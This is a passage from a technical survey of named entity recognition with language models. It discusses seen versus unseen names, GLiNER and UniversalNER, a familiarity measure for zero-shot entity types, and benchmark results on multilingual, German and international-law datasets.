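Many of the names may have been in Gemini's pretraining data. The epic is on the web, and the researchers say some exposure is possible, though they note that their entity types differ from those in earlier annotations. The new types would prevent Gemini from copying old labels, but it could still have learned in pretraining that Indra is a god. Its high recall is therefore good evidence that a current model can label names absent from the annotated data, but it doesn't show how well the model would label names absent from pretraining.

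Gemini's recall was 19 points lower on unseen names than on seen ones, even though the researchers never trained it on the annotated verses. Some seen names may have appeared in the examples in its prompt. But names in the training verses also tend to be more frequent in the epic, and a model is likely to have read more about them. Part of the much larger gap for the fine-tuned models may likewise be due to the rarity of the unseen names rather than their absence from the annotation.

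The researchers also picked out 1,227 mentions of ambiguous names whose correct type was not the name's most common one.

| Model, 18 types | Correct | Wrong type | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 8.3% | 25.7% | 66.0% |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 24.2% | 32.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 32.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 27.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 17.7% | 28.9% | 53.4% |
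| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 59.5% | 27.1% | 13.3% |

They conclude that fine-tuned models fall back on the most common type. The figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because "wrong type" covers all 17 wrong answers. Fine-tuning does not look like the cause either. Gemma chose the right type for 48% of the names it found after fine-tuning, compared with 38% when prompted. For Gemini, the figure was 69%.

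Context can also cause a model to predict a type that differs from the annotation. Gemini labelled the goddess Dānu as a deity in one verse and as a semi-divine being in another, depending on which of her relatives the verse mentioned.

### Models that take the name of a type as input

Gemini received the 18 types in its instructions. Smaller models can also accept types in words, and many developers use them because they are cheap to run. UniversalNER, from 2023, is an early example. Zhou and colleagues took about 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of public text, and had ChatGPT list every entity and its type, without fixing the types in advance. After filtering, they had 240,725 mentions and 13,020 types, from *person* to *immune response*. They then trained LLaMA models to list the mentions that answer the question "What describes X in the text?", where X is a type. Some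 questions were about types that were not in the passage, so that the models learned to return an empty list.

The larger of two models trained on labels from ChatGPT reached an average F1 of 43.4 across 43 datasets without training on any of them, compared with 34.9 for ChatGPT itself.

GLiNER does not write an answer. It computes a vector *k<sub>ij</sub>* for the stretch of text from position *i* to position *j* and a vector *q<sub>n</sub>* for each type name *n*. The score for a match is

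$$s_{ijn} = k_{ij}^{\top} q_n$$

The model turns the score into a probability and keeps the matches above a threshold. The set of types is open because any type a user can put into words has a vector.

The original design encodes the text and the type names together. Encoding them separately lets a developer compute the type vectors once and reuse them. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026) compared the two designs on seven multilingual benchmarks and found an average F1 of 48.9 for joint encoding and 42.7 for separate encoding. But joint encoding broke down with more than 250 types, when the names no longer fitted into one pass. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) presents a version of GLiNER with separate encoders for very large sets of types, and *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) extends the original design to relations between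 entities.

For models like these, "annotated training data" has to include the text that ChatGPT labelled, because a name missing from the CoNLL-2003 training set can still be among the 240,725 mentions from the Pile, labelled with a type.

### Type labels that the model has already seen

Developers usually describe such models as zero-shot. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, checked whether the entity types in the tests were new to the models. They trained a version of GLiNER on each of five large automatically annotated datasets and tested each version on seven benchmarks covering films, restaurants, politics and other subjects. Some of the training sets contained more than 80% of the test types under the same name. The models nearly always did better on those types than on new ones.

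An exact match of names misses pairs such as *corporation* and *organisation*, so Golde and colleagues also defined a graded measure. For a test type *t*, they compute the similarity between its name and the name of every training type, and count each training type once for every mention it has. With the 1,000 highest values in descending order, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>1000</sub>, the measure is

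$$\text{Familiarity}(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} s_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 1/k}$$

A value of 1 means the training data contains at least 1,000 mentions of the same type. Dividing by *k* gives the closest matches the most weight.

| Training data | Average familiarity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.56 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.70 | 38.0 |
| PileNER (the UniversalNER data) | 0.89 | 56.8 |
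| NuNER | 0.89 | 55.1 |
| AskNews | 0.90 | 58.5 |

The datasets also differ in quality, and LitSet leaves many names unlabelled, so filtering a single dataset is a fairer test. When Golde and colleagues kept only the NuNER types closest to the test types, F1 was 42.5, compared with 30.9 for moderately similar types and 23.7 for the least similar. With PileNER, the closest types again gave the highest F1 (43.5), but the least similar types did slightly better (29.8) than the moderately similar ones (26.2).

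Familiar types therefore inflate zero-shot scores, just as familiar names inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks. However, the measure does not cover names, and Golde and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out what a model learned in pretraining, such as the fact that Google is a technology company.

### Results for larger and newer models

The models trained on the most text do not lead every zero-shot test, so knowledge of names does not decide the score on its own. On the seven multilingual benchmarks of Golde, Haller and Akbik, GPT-5 averaged 34.7, below the open models Qwen3-32B (50.3) and Gemma3-27B (54.3). In *NER-D* (2026), which covers 13 German datasets, average zero-shot scores ranged from 43.0 to 50.7. GPT-5.4 mini was best on six datasets, but Gemma 4 12B had a higher average. An open model, Gemma-4-31B, was also the best zero-shot system in *PrionNER*.

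Differences in annotation rules lower all these scores. Golde and colleagues describe plausible answers in Shona, a language of southern Africa, that count as wrong only because the corpus marks the boundaries of names differently.

Larger models have a clear lead on specialised legal text. *IntLawNER* (2026) tested three of them on international law documents. The table gives F1 for four of the seven entity types.

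| System | Provisions | Treaties | Resolutions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 50.4 | 22.2 | 42.5 | 15.5 |
| GLiNER | 32.2 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.8 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.5 with five examples | 93.4 | 81.0 | 95.1 | 62.2 |

Many treaties are famous, so the large models may already know their names, but they may also be better at understanding what counts as a treaty under the instructions. The study does not score familiar and unfamiliar names separately. The last row suggests that understanding the instructions explains at least part of the result. Adding five examples, which can introduce only a few names, raised GPT-5.5's score by 6 points on provisions and 8 on resolutions, probably by showing where the annotators begin and end a mention.
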